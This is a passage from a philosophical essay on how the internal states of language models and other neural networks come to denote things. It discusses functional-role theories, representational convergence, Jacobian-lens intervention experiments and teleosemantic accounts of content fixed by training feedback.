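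Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what ties a sentence's inferential role to its truth-conditions in a two-factor theory. They asked why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if three is a prime number. Block replies that the theory places no restriction on which roles go with which truth-conditions, and that anyone who believes in both has to face the question. This is a fair defence of the theory, but in making it he concedes that inferential role, the internal factor, does not determine truth-conditions, the external one. A researcher who has mapped a feature's relations to other features has described the internal factor and still has to establish what the feature denotes.

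Fodor and Lepore also objected that the theory leads to *holism*. Some inferences, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male", seem to belong to a word's meaning, while others only reflect what a person believes. Without a principled way to draw this line, every relation counts towards meaning, and a change in any one of them changes the meaning of everything. Each round of further training slightly shifts many of a network's internal relations, so a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" could become wrong after any round.

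One response Block describes is to count only the relations that explain the rest. Another is to require only similar meanings, not identical ones. Similarity looks more promising for networks, where two versions of a model rarely have exactly the same relations, but it requires a way to measure how similar two roles are.

Even with such a measure, a role includes the system's mistakes. Block recalls Saul Kripke's example of someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5. This person may be adding badly or correctly using a different function that matches addition everywhere else but gives 5 here. If a network gave this answer, a complete record of its actual transitions would not show whether the answer was an error.

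### Meaning without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) is the best-known attempt to apply the theory to language models. It replies to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus can say sensible things about coconuts but could not pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text cannot acquire meanings.

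Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning comes from reference. People understand "justice", which has no discernible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to any particular kind of object. A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Something is a stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery, and a model that has learned these relations has learned an important part of what the term means. A model can learn them from text because human concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out what they mean, and that we cannot work this out from its architecture and training data.

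Their evidence includes two studies of how well text conveys relations. One found that a model trained on text could recover key parts of the geometry of colour. The other found that language models could line up their internal structure with the real one after a few examples that connected words to the world. These results show that a model can learn a lot of structure without perception. But the examples in the second study connected part of a structure to the world so that the rest could be connected too, as the camera did in the spider network.

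*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual-role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns how close words are in a model's internal space, which does not show that one can be inferred from another. "Hot" and "cold" are close in many such spaces, but "hot" does not imply "cold". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world, because words link perception to action.

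*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and denies that a language model's "and" has any meaning. The word is the hardest case for the critics because it doesn't refer to anything. If a network reliably made the right transitions with "and", a functional-role theorist would require little more, except perhaps that the network accept the sentences it joins rather than just produce them.

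*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's suggestion that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. If so, what a state denotes would depend on something outside the network as well as on the state's role inside it.

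Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They also say that having the right relations allows one to work out the reference. Somebody who can already recognise letters and payments can work out which things are postage stamps this way, but a system that cannot recognise anything cannot. Their argument supports the claim that a state in a language model can mean something, which may be nearly all we want to know about a state for "justice". But it leaves open whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature denotes the bridge.

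### Do models converge on one reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network works with images and another with text. It attributes this to all the networks approximating the same underlying reality. If so, one might hope that the shared structure would determine what the states denote.

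To measure how alike two models are, researchers give both of them matched inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and record the activations. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because the models have different neurons, so they compare relations between inputs. One method, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. Another, *mutual k-nearest neighbours* (mKNN), finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model and asks how many of them the models agree on:

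mKNN = the average over all inputs i of |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

where Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the neighbours of input i in the two models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such measures even when nothing connects them. For unrelated random activations, the expected CKA score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. The chance score for mKNN is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. It is only about 1% in their main experiment, which used 10 neighbours and 1,024 picture–text pairs. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

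To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score s, whose maximum is 1:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, their representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise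 argue that matching neighbours is a much weaker criterion than the convergence Huh and colleagues claimed.

Even a perfect alignment score between two models would not determine what their states denote. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment measures rely on covariation and so cannot solve the disjunction problem. If both models group a cow seen at night with horses, their agreement raises the score, and the measure cannot distinguish this shared mistake from correct agreement. The permutation argument also applies. The score depends only on the models' activations, so we could reassign what both models' states denote without changing the score.

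Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the agreement between pictures and text needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that both models respond to the scene that a picture and its caption have in common. This is a good reason to think that their states carry information about more than pixels or spelling. But many properties of a scene could produce the same neighbours, and Landau and Keren note that the evidence is compatible with models simply developing similar useful structures from large datasets. They recommend studying what activations do for a model during a particular task.

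### The spider in the language model

Some of the strongest recent evidence about what internal states do comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), a study of several Claude models. Its main tool is the *Jacobian lens*, which finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that disposes the model to produce that token now or later. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change in one layer's activations h would affect the activations at the final layer, and averaged this over positions in a thousand texts:

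J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The model's usual output step then converts the result into token scores. Averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to output from what it is about to output in one text.

Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps put the predicted answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the "spider" direction had some "8" mixed into it, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect about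 17% earlier in the model's depth, so the model apparently used "spider" before it had worked out the answer.

The same direction can also serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

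In another test, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part, which was the part closest to words, accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

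A state's role also depended on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's internal "Spanish" direction for its "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in both tasks, but swapping it changed the output in only one, so a label justified for answering questions may not be justified for continuing text.

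In these experiments, the model's "spider" direction leads to conclusions about spiders, and replacing it with "ant" often leads to the corresponding conclusions about ants. This is the kind of inferential role that Piantadosi and Hill's evidence largely lacked, and it goes well beyond related words being close together. The swaps fail often enough to show that the lens directions don't fully account for the model's inferences, and the lens can name only concepts that have a single token. Still, a functional-role theorist has good grounds for saying that the direction plays much of the role of the concept *spider* in these tasks.

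But the leg experiment has the same structure as the network with states P, Q, R and S. We could read the "spider" direction as denoting ants and "8" as denoting six, and the swap would have exactly the same result. Nobody would take this reading seriously, because we know what "spider" means in English. But the lens identifies each direction by a token, and English speakers supply the connection between that token and spiders. The experiments do not show whether the direction denotes the animals or only the word.

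Fodor raised a similar objection to computer-inspired versions of functional-role semantics. He compared them to explaining what "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means by telling us how to look the sentence up in a library, where the search only finds more words. Block answers that long-arm roles include causal chains outside the machine. Gurnee and colleagues traced the role of the "spider" direction as far as the model's output, so a researcher who claims that the direction denotes spiders still has to find a causal chain connecting it to spiders.

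## How selection, learning and success can fix content

A causal chain from spiders to an internal state does not by itself settle what the state denotes, because the chain also runs through light, eyes and perhaps words. Dewey's circuit leaves a similar gap. Several philosophers have tried to close it by asking why a state came to have its role. In their theories, known as *teleosemantics*, a state's content depends on its function.

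A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is why animals have hearts today. Something can have a function in this sense and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so. Similarly, a state whose function is to occur with horses fails when it occurs with a cow at night, so this account allows for error.

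Functions also explain why representation runs in only one direction. A map and a coastline correlate with each other, but only the map is about anything. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, notes in *Teleosemantics!* that mapmakers change the map to fit the coast and leave the coast alone. He concludes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The philosophers discussed below mostly require something slightly different, that a state's connection with the world has been useful.

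### Dretske on learned indicators

Fred Dretske began with information. On his definition, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given normal background conditions, R never occurs without C:

P(C | R) = 1

A state cannot indicate something that is absent, so indication alone does not allow for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

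In his 1988 theory, this function comes from learning. Suppose a light goes on only when there is a peanut to an animal's right. The light causes a state in the animal's brain that at first has no particular effect on its limbs. The animal happens to reach to the right while the light is on, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to do the same again. Eventually the state reliably causes the reaching. It acquired this effect because it correlated with peanuts on the right, so it represents a peanut on the right. If an experimenter later turns on the light without supplying a peanut, the state misrepresents what is there.

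Dewey had already said that the result of an action must change what a state leads to. Dretske derives content from that change by finding the fact about the surroundings that explains it. For the child with the candle, the fact is that the flame was hot.

The explanation does not always single out one fact. In 1986 Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby will lead the bacteria up to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, this is a mistake. But their function may be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they have performed it perfectly.

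To solve this, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing. No fixed list of signs would then cover everything the state responds to, but the thing they indicate would stay the same. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. The requirement also seems to deny content to an animal's unlearned perceptual states, and Dretske appears to have later dropped it as a general requirement.

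### Millikan on the user of a signal

Ruth Millikan's theory also covers unlearned states. She holds that a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to each other. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist.

Her standard example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. For example, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun (Shea 2018, *Representation in Cognitive Science*). In the past, flying to that place after that dance fed the colony when nectar was there. The dance therefore means that there is nectar at that place, and it is false if there is none.

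The condition need not hold most of the time. Few sperm fertilise an egg, but sperm exist because some have. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the dives that saved lives happened when there was danger, so the slap still means danger. By Dretske's strict definition, such an unreliable signal would not indicate danger.

The bees also needed gravity and oxygen to succeed, but nobody thinks the dance is about gravity. Defenders of Millikan reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, which excludes gravity because it is present whether or not a bee dances.

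On this theory, the return and the adjustment that Dewey described can happen over generations. Dewey's child had to be burned first, but a bee can respond correctly to its first dance because selection has already acted on its ancestors. The theory also does not require, as Bickhard does, that a system be able to detect its own errors. On Millikan's account, a frog that swallows a plastic fly has made a mistake even if it never finds out, because its state denotes frog food.

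Learned states are harder for her to explain. If infants have an evolved mechanism for tracking individuals by their faces, then a state it produces in response to a baby's father has the function of tracking him. Many learning mechanisms have no such specific function. Shea's example is a person who learns to recognise the song of a loon, a kind of water bird, just by hearing it often. The mechanism evolved to find useful patterns, and that function does not settle whether the new state denotes loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Shea thinks the state can acquire a more specific function once it guides behaviour and feedback reinforces that behaviour. A state that has only registered a pattern in its input does not yet have such a function.

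### Success semantics

Dewey gives no principle for getting from a circuit to what it denotes. The clearest statement of such a principle is *success semantics*, an idea from Frank Ramsey in 1927 that J. T. Whyte developed in 1990. On this view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone wants food and a belief leads them to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to succeed.

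The definition needs repairs. Nobody goes to the fridge because of one belief, since they also need to know where the fridge is. The philosopher David Papineau suggests applying the formula to sets of beliefs and working out what each belief contributes by comparing the sets it belongs to. But even if all of someone's beliefs are true, the trip can fail for reasons they have never thought about, such as a sudden lack of oxygen. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude these background conditions.

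The formula also assumes that desires already have content. Papineau says that a desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. This works for hunger, but less well for somebody's wish to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, because that wish has no history of producing useful effects. Papineau could reply that such a wish combines concepts that got their content in simpler cases, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would have to explain this in detail.

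To apply success semantics to a neural network, we have to find something that plays the role of a desire. A reward or a loss is the obvious candidate, provided that whether the network gets the reward or lowers the loss depends on the state of the world. If a network can lower its loss only by matching a stored text, then success for that network is matching the text.

### Shea's task functions

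Shea's theory keeps the links to success and feedback but does without beliefs, desires and consumers. We can describe how a system's wiring turns inputs into outputs without mentioning the world. Shea (2013) argues in *Naturalising Representational Content* that content explains how the wiring enables the system to deal with its surroundings. So we first have to establish what the system achieves there.

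Shea calls such an achievement a *task function*. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Robustness. The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different relevant circumstances.
2. Stabilisation. The outcome's past consequences help to explain why the system produces it now. They may do so through natural selection, by keeping the organism alive, or through learning from feedback. A designer's intention can take the place of such a history.

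A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points. This outcome is not robust in Shea's sense, because the ball shakes the same way whatever happens to it. Flower closing is not robust either in a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but it just about qualifies in a plant that also responds to light.

The list of stabilising processes is deliberately short. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Critics pointed out that a leaking gas hose would then have the function of leaking, if the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The hose does not meet Shea's condition, because it is not an organism, does not learn and has no ancestors. A person in an experiment meets the condition if they have learned, by earning points on a screen,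 to touch one small circle and avoid another. The points explain why the person still reaches for that circle, even though they do not keep anybody alive. Such learning can take a single episode, as it may have for the child with the candle.

Once we know the task function, we look inside the system for states that stand in useful relations to the world. A state may correlate with something, or a set of states may have a structure that matches a structure in the world, as a map's layout matches the terrain. Any state has many such relations, and its content comes from the one that explains how the system performs its task function.

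Shea's account supplies what Dewey's lacked, a basis for counting an outcome as a success for the system itself. An outcome counts as a success because feedback, selection or survival has stabilised it, regardless of what an observer thinks. Bickhard based success on self-maintenance, which would exclude most machines. For Shea, learning alone is enough, so a machine that is in no danger of dying can have states with content.

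Some critics, including Michael Rescorla, think the theory makes it too easy for something to count as a representation, and the plant with two cues illustrates their worry. If they are right, meeting Shea's conditions would not be enough for content, and a researcher would need more evidence than the theory requires.

Shea dropped consumers because they are hard to find in a brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, discusses the same difficulty. Each part of the brain connects to many others, many states are far removed from both senses and muscles, and signals travel in loops. If part A sends signals to part B and B sends signals back, each of them is both a producer and a consumer. (Such an internal cycle is not an environmental loop, since the signals that come back need not carry any result of the system's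 actions.)

Artiga thinks the producer–consumer model can survive. Neuroscientists already argue about which of two brain areas involved in seeing faces sends its results to the other. One piece of evidence is that some patients with damage to the supposed sender can still tell that something is a face. For more complicated arrangements, he proposes models from evolutionary game theory, in which several senders and receivers adapt to one another. Shea's approach requires only an account of what a state contributes to the performance of the whole system. This avoids the search for a consumer, but separating one state's contribution from the rest may be just as hard in a network full of loops.

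### A wall and a shadow

A small calculation shows how these theories solve the disjunction problem. A hypothetical agent drives around a yard for 1,000 steps, with a wall ahead on 200 of them, a shadow on 100 and a clear path on 700. One of its units fires at 190 of the walls, 60 of the shadows and nothing else. When the unit fires, the agent turns. The penalty is 1 for a turn, 20 for a collision and 0 for driving through a shadow. Learning keeps the connection between the unit and the wheels if that connection lowers the total penalty. The agent's avoidance of walls is also robust, because it works for walls of different colours and from different angles.

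An agent that never turned would hit all 200 walls, for a total penalty of 4,000. With the unit, the agent receives a penalty of 250 for making 250 turns and 200 for hitting the 10 walls that the unit missed. The total is 450, so the unit reduces the penalty by 3,550.

| What is ahead | Steps | Firings | Saved per firing | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 200 | 190 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 3,610 |
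| Shadow | 100 | 60 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −60 |
| Clear path | 700 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | – | 3,550 |

Learning kept the unit because of the walls, so the unit denotes walls and its 60 firings at shadows are errors. If the shadows were removed from the yard, the unit would save 3,610, slightly more than before. If the walls were removed instead, it would save nothing and waste 60, and learning would remove the connection. By correlation alone, "wall or shadow" would be the best label, because it fits all 250 firings, while "wall" fits only 190 (76%).

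The unit would still be useful if it were wrong far more often. If it fired at 2,000 shadows and the same 190 walls, about 91% of its firings would be errors, but it would still save 1,610. As with the beaver's false alarms, a label's hit rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is right.

It also creates a difficulty for Demski's formula that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect *accurately*. Turning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wall is above 1 in 20, so even an agent that weighed the consequences perfectly would turn at many things that are not walls. Learning has therefore made the unit useful without necessarily making it accurate.

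The unit might instead denote "a more than 5% chance of a wall", in which case many of its firings at shadows would be correct. One reason to prefer "wall" is that only walls damage the agent, and the chance of a wall matters only because some of the things ahead are walls. This reason is weaker than the one for rejecting "wall or shadow", because a rule of firing when the chance exceeds 5% would also explain how the agent keeps its losses low.

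Now suppose the agent runs on solar power and loses 20 in charge for each shadow it drives through. Without the unit, it would lose 6,000 to walls and shadows. With the unit, it loses 250 to turns, 200 to the 10 walls it hits and 800 to the 40 shadows it enters, for a total of 1,250. The unit therefore reduces the loss by 4,750, of which 3,610 comes from walls and 1,140 from shadows. If learning keeps the unit under these conditions, shadows are part of the reason. The firings at shadows are then correct, and the 40 shadows at which the unit did not fire are misses. "Wall or shadow" is now a reasonable label, although "something harmful ahead" fits the figures equally well.

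If driving through a shadow costs c, the shadow firings contribute 60 × (c − 1) to the saving. They lower the saving when c is below 1 and raise it when c is above 1. When c is 2, they contribute only 60 of the 3,670 saved. The theories set no threshold for how large a contribution must be to change the content, so there will be borderline cases.

The unit still denotes walls when somebody first fits the solar panel, because its history with walls explains why it is there. If learning continues, the harm that shadows do to the agent gradually becomes part of the explanation of why the connection persists. Some philosophers of biology likewise define functions by *recent* selection. This fits emus, whose wings no longer have the function of flight, although selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for it. If an engineer freezes the agent's weights before fitting the panel, learning cannot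 give the unit a new function, so it goes on denoting walls however much the shadows harm the agent.

### What the history leaves open

If every solid object in the yard is a wall, then reading a state as "wall" or as "solid object" explains its benefit equally well. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar case. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly flies, and flies are food. Millikan says that the frog's state denotes food, because food made snapping worthwhile. Manolo Martínez says it denotes flies, because that natural kind explains why those features usually occur together.

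Karen Neander gives a third answer, that the state denotes something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a perceptual state denotes what the perceptual system was selected to respond to, and a system can only have been selected for responses it can make. The frog's eyes and brain respond to how a thing looks, not to its food value. Applied to the agent, this theory would favour the wall's appearance over its solidity. If the shadows share that appearance, firing at them would be correct after all.

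Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the disagreement clearly. The kimu are imaginary creatures that were originally colour-blind, until a mutation gave some of them a state that occurs in response to red and that they enjoy being in. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps kimu avoid the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state denotes the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk over to a red flag planted in the middle of a group of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state denotes red, and Neander's theory gives the same answer. Millikan accepts her theory's result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She points out that a tortoise can represent something as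 food even though being nutritious is not a visible property.

A network that learns to respond to one property, but is rewarded because of another, is in the same position as the kimu. A researcher can report which property the state responds to and which one led to the reward, even if they can't choose between the theories. Some philosophers also accept that content can be indeterminate in simple cases. Karl Bergman compares the frog's state to a vague word. Indeterminacy between "wall" and "solid object" seems acceptable, at least until the agent meets a pillar, which is solid but not a wall. It is less acceptable when the 60 firings at shadows are errors under one candidate content and correct under another.

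### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would walk home, greet Davidson's friends and talk about philosophy, and nobody would notice a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so most teleosemantic theories imply that none of his states is about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

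Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so Swampman is no more a counterexample to it than an imaginary liquid that behaves like water is to the claim that water is H₂O. Shea replies that we use content to explain why a system succeeds or fails. When Swampman first appears, it is unclear that any of his behaviour would count as success, so there is nothing yet for content to explain.

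Shea admits that this does not save theories that rely on evolution alone. Once Swampman starts moving around, some of what he does will keep him alive, and he will repeat or change his behaviour depending on the results. He then has successes that need explaining, although he still has no ancestors. On Shea's theory, his states begin to have content at that point, so the history that content requires can be quite short.

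In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two meanings of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process made it fit its purpose, and structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves that purpose. Swampman is structurally optimised from the start. But somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas have probably drifted for an instant into the shape of "1+1=2", and if structural optimisation is enough for meaning, that gas means something too. Demski regards this as a choice between two notions, each with a drawback. He adds that even someone who requires historical optimisation can accept that Swampman will have meaningful thoughts fairly soon, because his brain will begin adjusting them to his surroundings, whereas the gas will disperse.

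James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, objects that without history the theory is no longer teleosemantics. He would still credit Swampman with content because Swampman, unlike the gas, has parts that produce internal states and parts that use them. But he concedes that this may leave it unclear *which* use determines the content. This is a serious problem, because the main attraction of a history was that it could pick out walls from everything else that correlates with a firing.

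The Swampman case is a little less fanciful for neural networks. Suppose an engineer draws a network's weights at random and they happen to match the trained agent's exactly. If this network goes on learning in the yard, it will soon be in the same position as Swampman. If its weights are frozen, it neither learns nor keeps an organism alive, so its unit does not denote walls unless somebody gives it a function by choosing it for a job. The trained agent's unit does denote walls, even though the weights are identical. An ordinary copy of the trained agent differs from the random network because it exists as a result of what the original learned. The theories therefore imply that nobody can tell what a unit denotes from the weights alone.

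### Do the theories presuppose content?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more general objection by asking how a physical system *first* comes to have representations. By representations, Wu means states that are directed at something, that the system uses in a way sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Teleosemantics explains content through mechanisms that evolved because their states guided behaviour. Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose content, but argues that a system whose states guide behaviour in the right way is already organised to use content. If we explain that organisation by an earlier round of selection, the same question arises about the earlier system. Wu raises a similar objection to Shea's account, which requires a suitable architecture around each state.

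Before the agent in the yard learns anything, its unit fires at some shapes and not at others, and a weak connection runs from the unit to the wheels. Sometimes a firing turns the wheels and the agent misses a wall. The lower penalty strengthens the connection, and this repeats until the agent regularly turns at walls. We can describe all this in terms of firings, turns, collisions and penalties, without mentioning content. This suggests that the "use" of the unit is a causal connection that grew stronger because of its results.

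Wu anticipates this kind of reply and says that a physical description does not explain why the states *count* as representations. Teleosemantics tries to explain this by proposing that a state represents walls in virtue of having such a history and such a role. One can reject the proposal, for instance because a training program registers the collisions rather than the agent, so the errors are not errors by the agent's own standards. That would be a reason to think the conditions are too weak, not that they are circular. Wu's charge of circularity is more damaging to a theory that treats "using a state as a guide" as basic and does not say what such use involves.

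Wu also limits the objection to how representation begins, and does not deny that teleosemantics can determine *which* content a state has if it has any. That is all we need to choose between "wall" and "shadow" for a unit we already accept as a representation. Wu thinks it is an open question whether language models' states have content of this kind at all, because training on text may produce states that only reflect the statistics of the text.

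## Finding the feedback loop in a given network

A probe may find the same pattern in a network trained on text and in a network trained by trial and error. On the theories of Dewey, Bickhard and Shea, the two patterns can still differ in content, and one of them may have none, because different kinds of correction shaped them. A researcher who relies on such a theory has to find out what corrected the network and whether the correction reached the state in question. This comes down to three questions:

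1. Return. Does the system's output change what comes back to it?
2. Path. Does the internal state lie on that path, so that it helps to produce the output and the result can adjust what it leads to?
3. Dependence. Does the result depend on the relation between the state and the thing named?

Together these questions cover all of Dewey's conditions for content except the stake, which a reward or penalty has to supply. The answers are all yes for the agent that learned to avoid walls in a yard. Turning changes whether the agent hits anything, the unit causes the turn, and the penalty strengthens or weakens the unit's connection to the wheels. The penalty also depends on whether a wall was there. If the agent had another unit that fired near walls but affected nothing, a probe could detect walls from it equally well. But that unit would not be on the path, so no collision would have corrected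 it.

Dependence is easy to overlook, but one way to check it is to imagine that the thing named is missing while everything the network receives and does stays the same. If the agent drives straight ahead, the penalty is 20 when there is a wall and 0 when there is only a painted sheet that looks like one. But if the Golden Gate Bridge had collapsed the night before Claude 3 Sonnet began training on existing text, the model's error on every sentence of that text would have been the same.

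### Four kinds of correction

In the first phase of training, a language model learns by reducing its error against recorded data, as many simpler systems do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that scores mortgage applicants with a neural network called SmartCredit. The programmers had millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. They ran each case through the network, compared the output with the assessor's score, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The error depends on the network's output, but the network's surroundings do not respond to that output, since the assessor's score and the next case are the same whatever the network does.

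The training error depends on what the assessors wrote, and repayment affects it only so far as it influenced them. Suppose an assessor misjudged somebody who went on to repay every loan. The data list this person as a bad risk, so training penalises the network for getting the case right, even though the bank tells customers that the score represents how creditworthy they are.

In reward from interaction, the network's output affects its surroundings, and the network then receives a numerical reward and a new input that reflects what has happened. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses this to distinguish reinforcement learning from *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and no input depends on earlier outputs. Some systems fall in between, such as those facing a *bandit problem*, where the system has to find out which of several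 options gives the highest reward. Its choice affects the reward but not the situation it faces next.

A network can also adjust within one run while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a language model looks for a file, receives a message that no such file exists, and tries another folder. This is an environmental loop because the result of the model's action changed what it did next, but the change lasts only as long as the message remains in the model's input. Ordinary text generation does not involve such a loop, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input without anything outside the model responding.

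Finally, developers may retrain a network after deployment. If users complain that a chatbot sends them to restaurants that have closed, the developers can add corrected examples to the training data for the next version. The consequences of the chatbot's output then affect the next version's training through users and developers. But if the developers start the new version from random weights, no state of the old one survives for the complaints to correct. If they continue from the old weights, a state may survive, and a researcher would have to check whether relevant complaints went into the new training data.

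### From image classifiers to robots

Butlin's example of supervised learning is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each picture, AlexNet assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories, and training adjusted its weights to favour the correct label. Its outputs had no effect on which picture came next, so it had training feedback but no environmental loop. A pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas still lies on the path from picture to label, because it raises the probability of "panda". Since the error depends on the stored label, the clearest content it could fix for the pattern is "picture of the sort that people label 'panda'".

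A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, with the next word in place of the label. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, gives the example of the text "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", where training raises the probability that the model gives to "way". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 2.30 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The next training sentence would have been the same if the model had favoured "kitchen".

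This is also true when the text records actions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to output mostly legal moves, but its own moves never won or lost a game during training. A state could come to denote that a certain square is occupied, because this affects which moves can follow. It is harder to see how a state could come to denote a winning position, because who was winning affected the training error only through the recorded moves.

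Chat models usually get further training on human ratings. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which its developers made from the text predictor GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its responses to prompts. In this training, the model's output does affect the feedback, because different answers get different scores. If raters look up a museum's opening hours before scoring an answer about them, the reward depends on the actual hours, but if they go by how convincing the answer sounds, it depends only on their opinion. Without records of how the raters worked, a researcher can claim that ratings correct states for tone or apparent helpfulness, but not for factual accuracy.

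We can't tell from a training method's name whether training involved any interaction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which somebody preferred. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count DPO as reinforcement learning but note that it does not sample new answers from the model during training. If the pairs come from a stored collection, the error is measured against recorded data.

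Developers train reasoning models with rewards that a program can check. According to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the dominant algorithm has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

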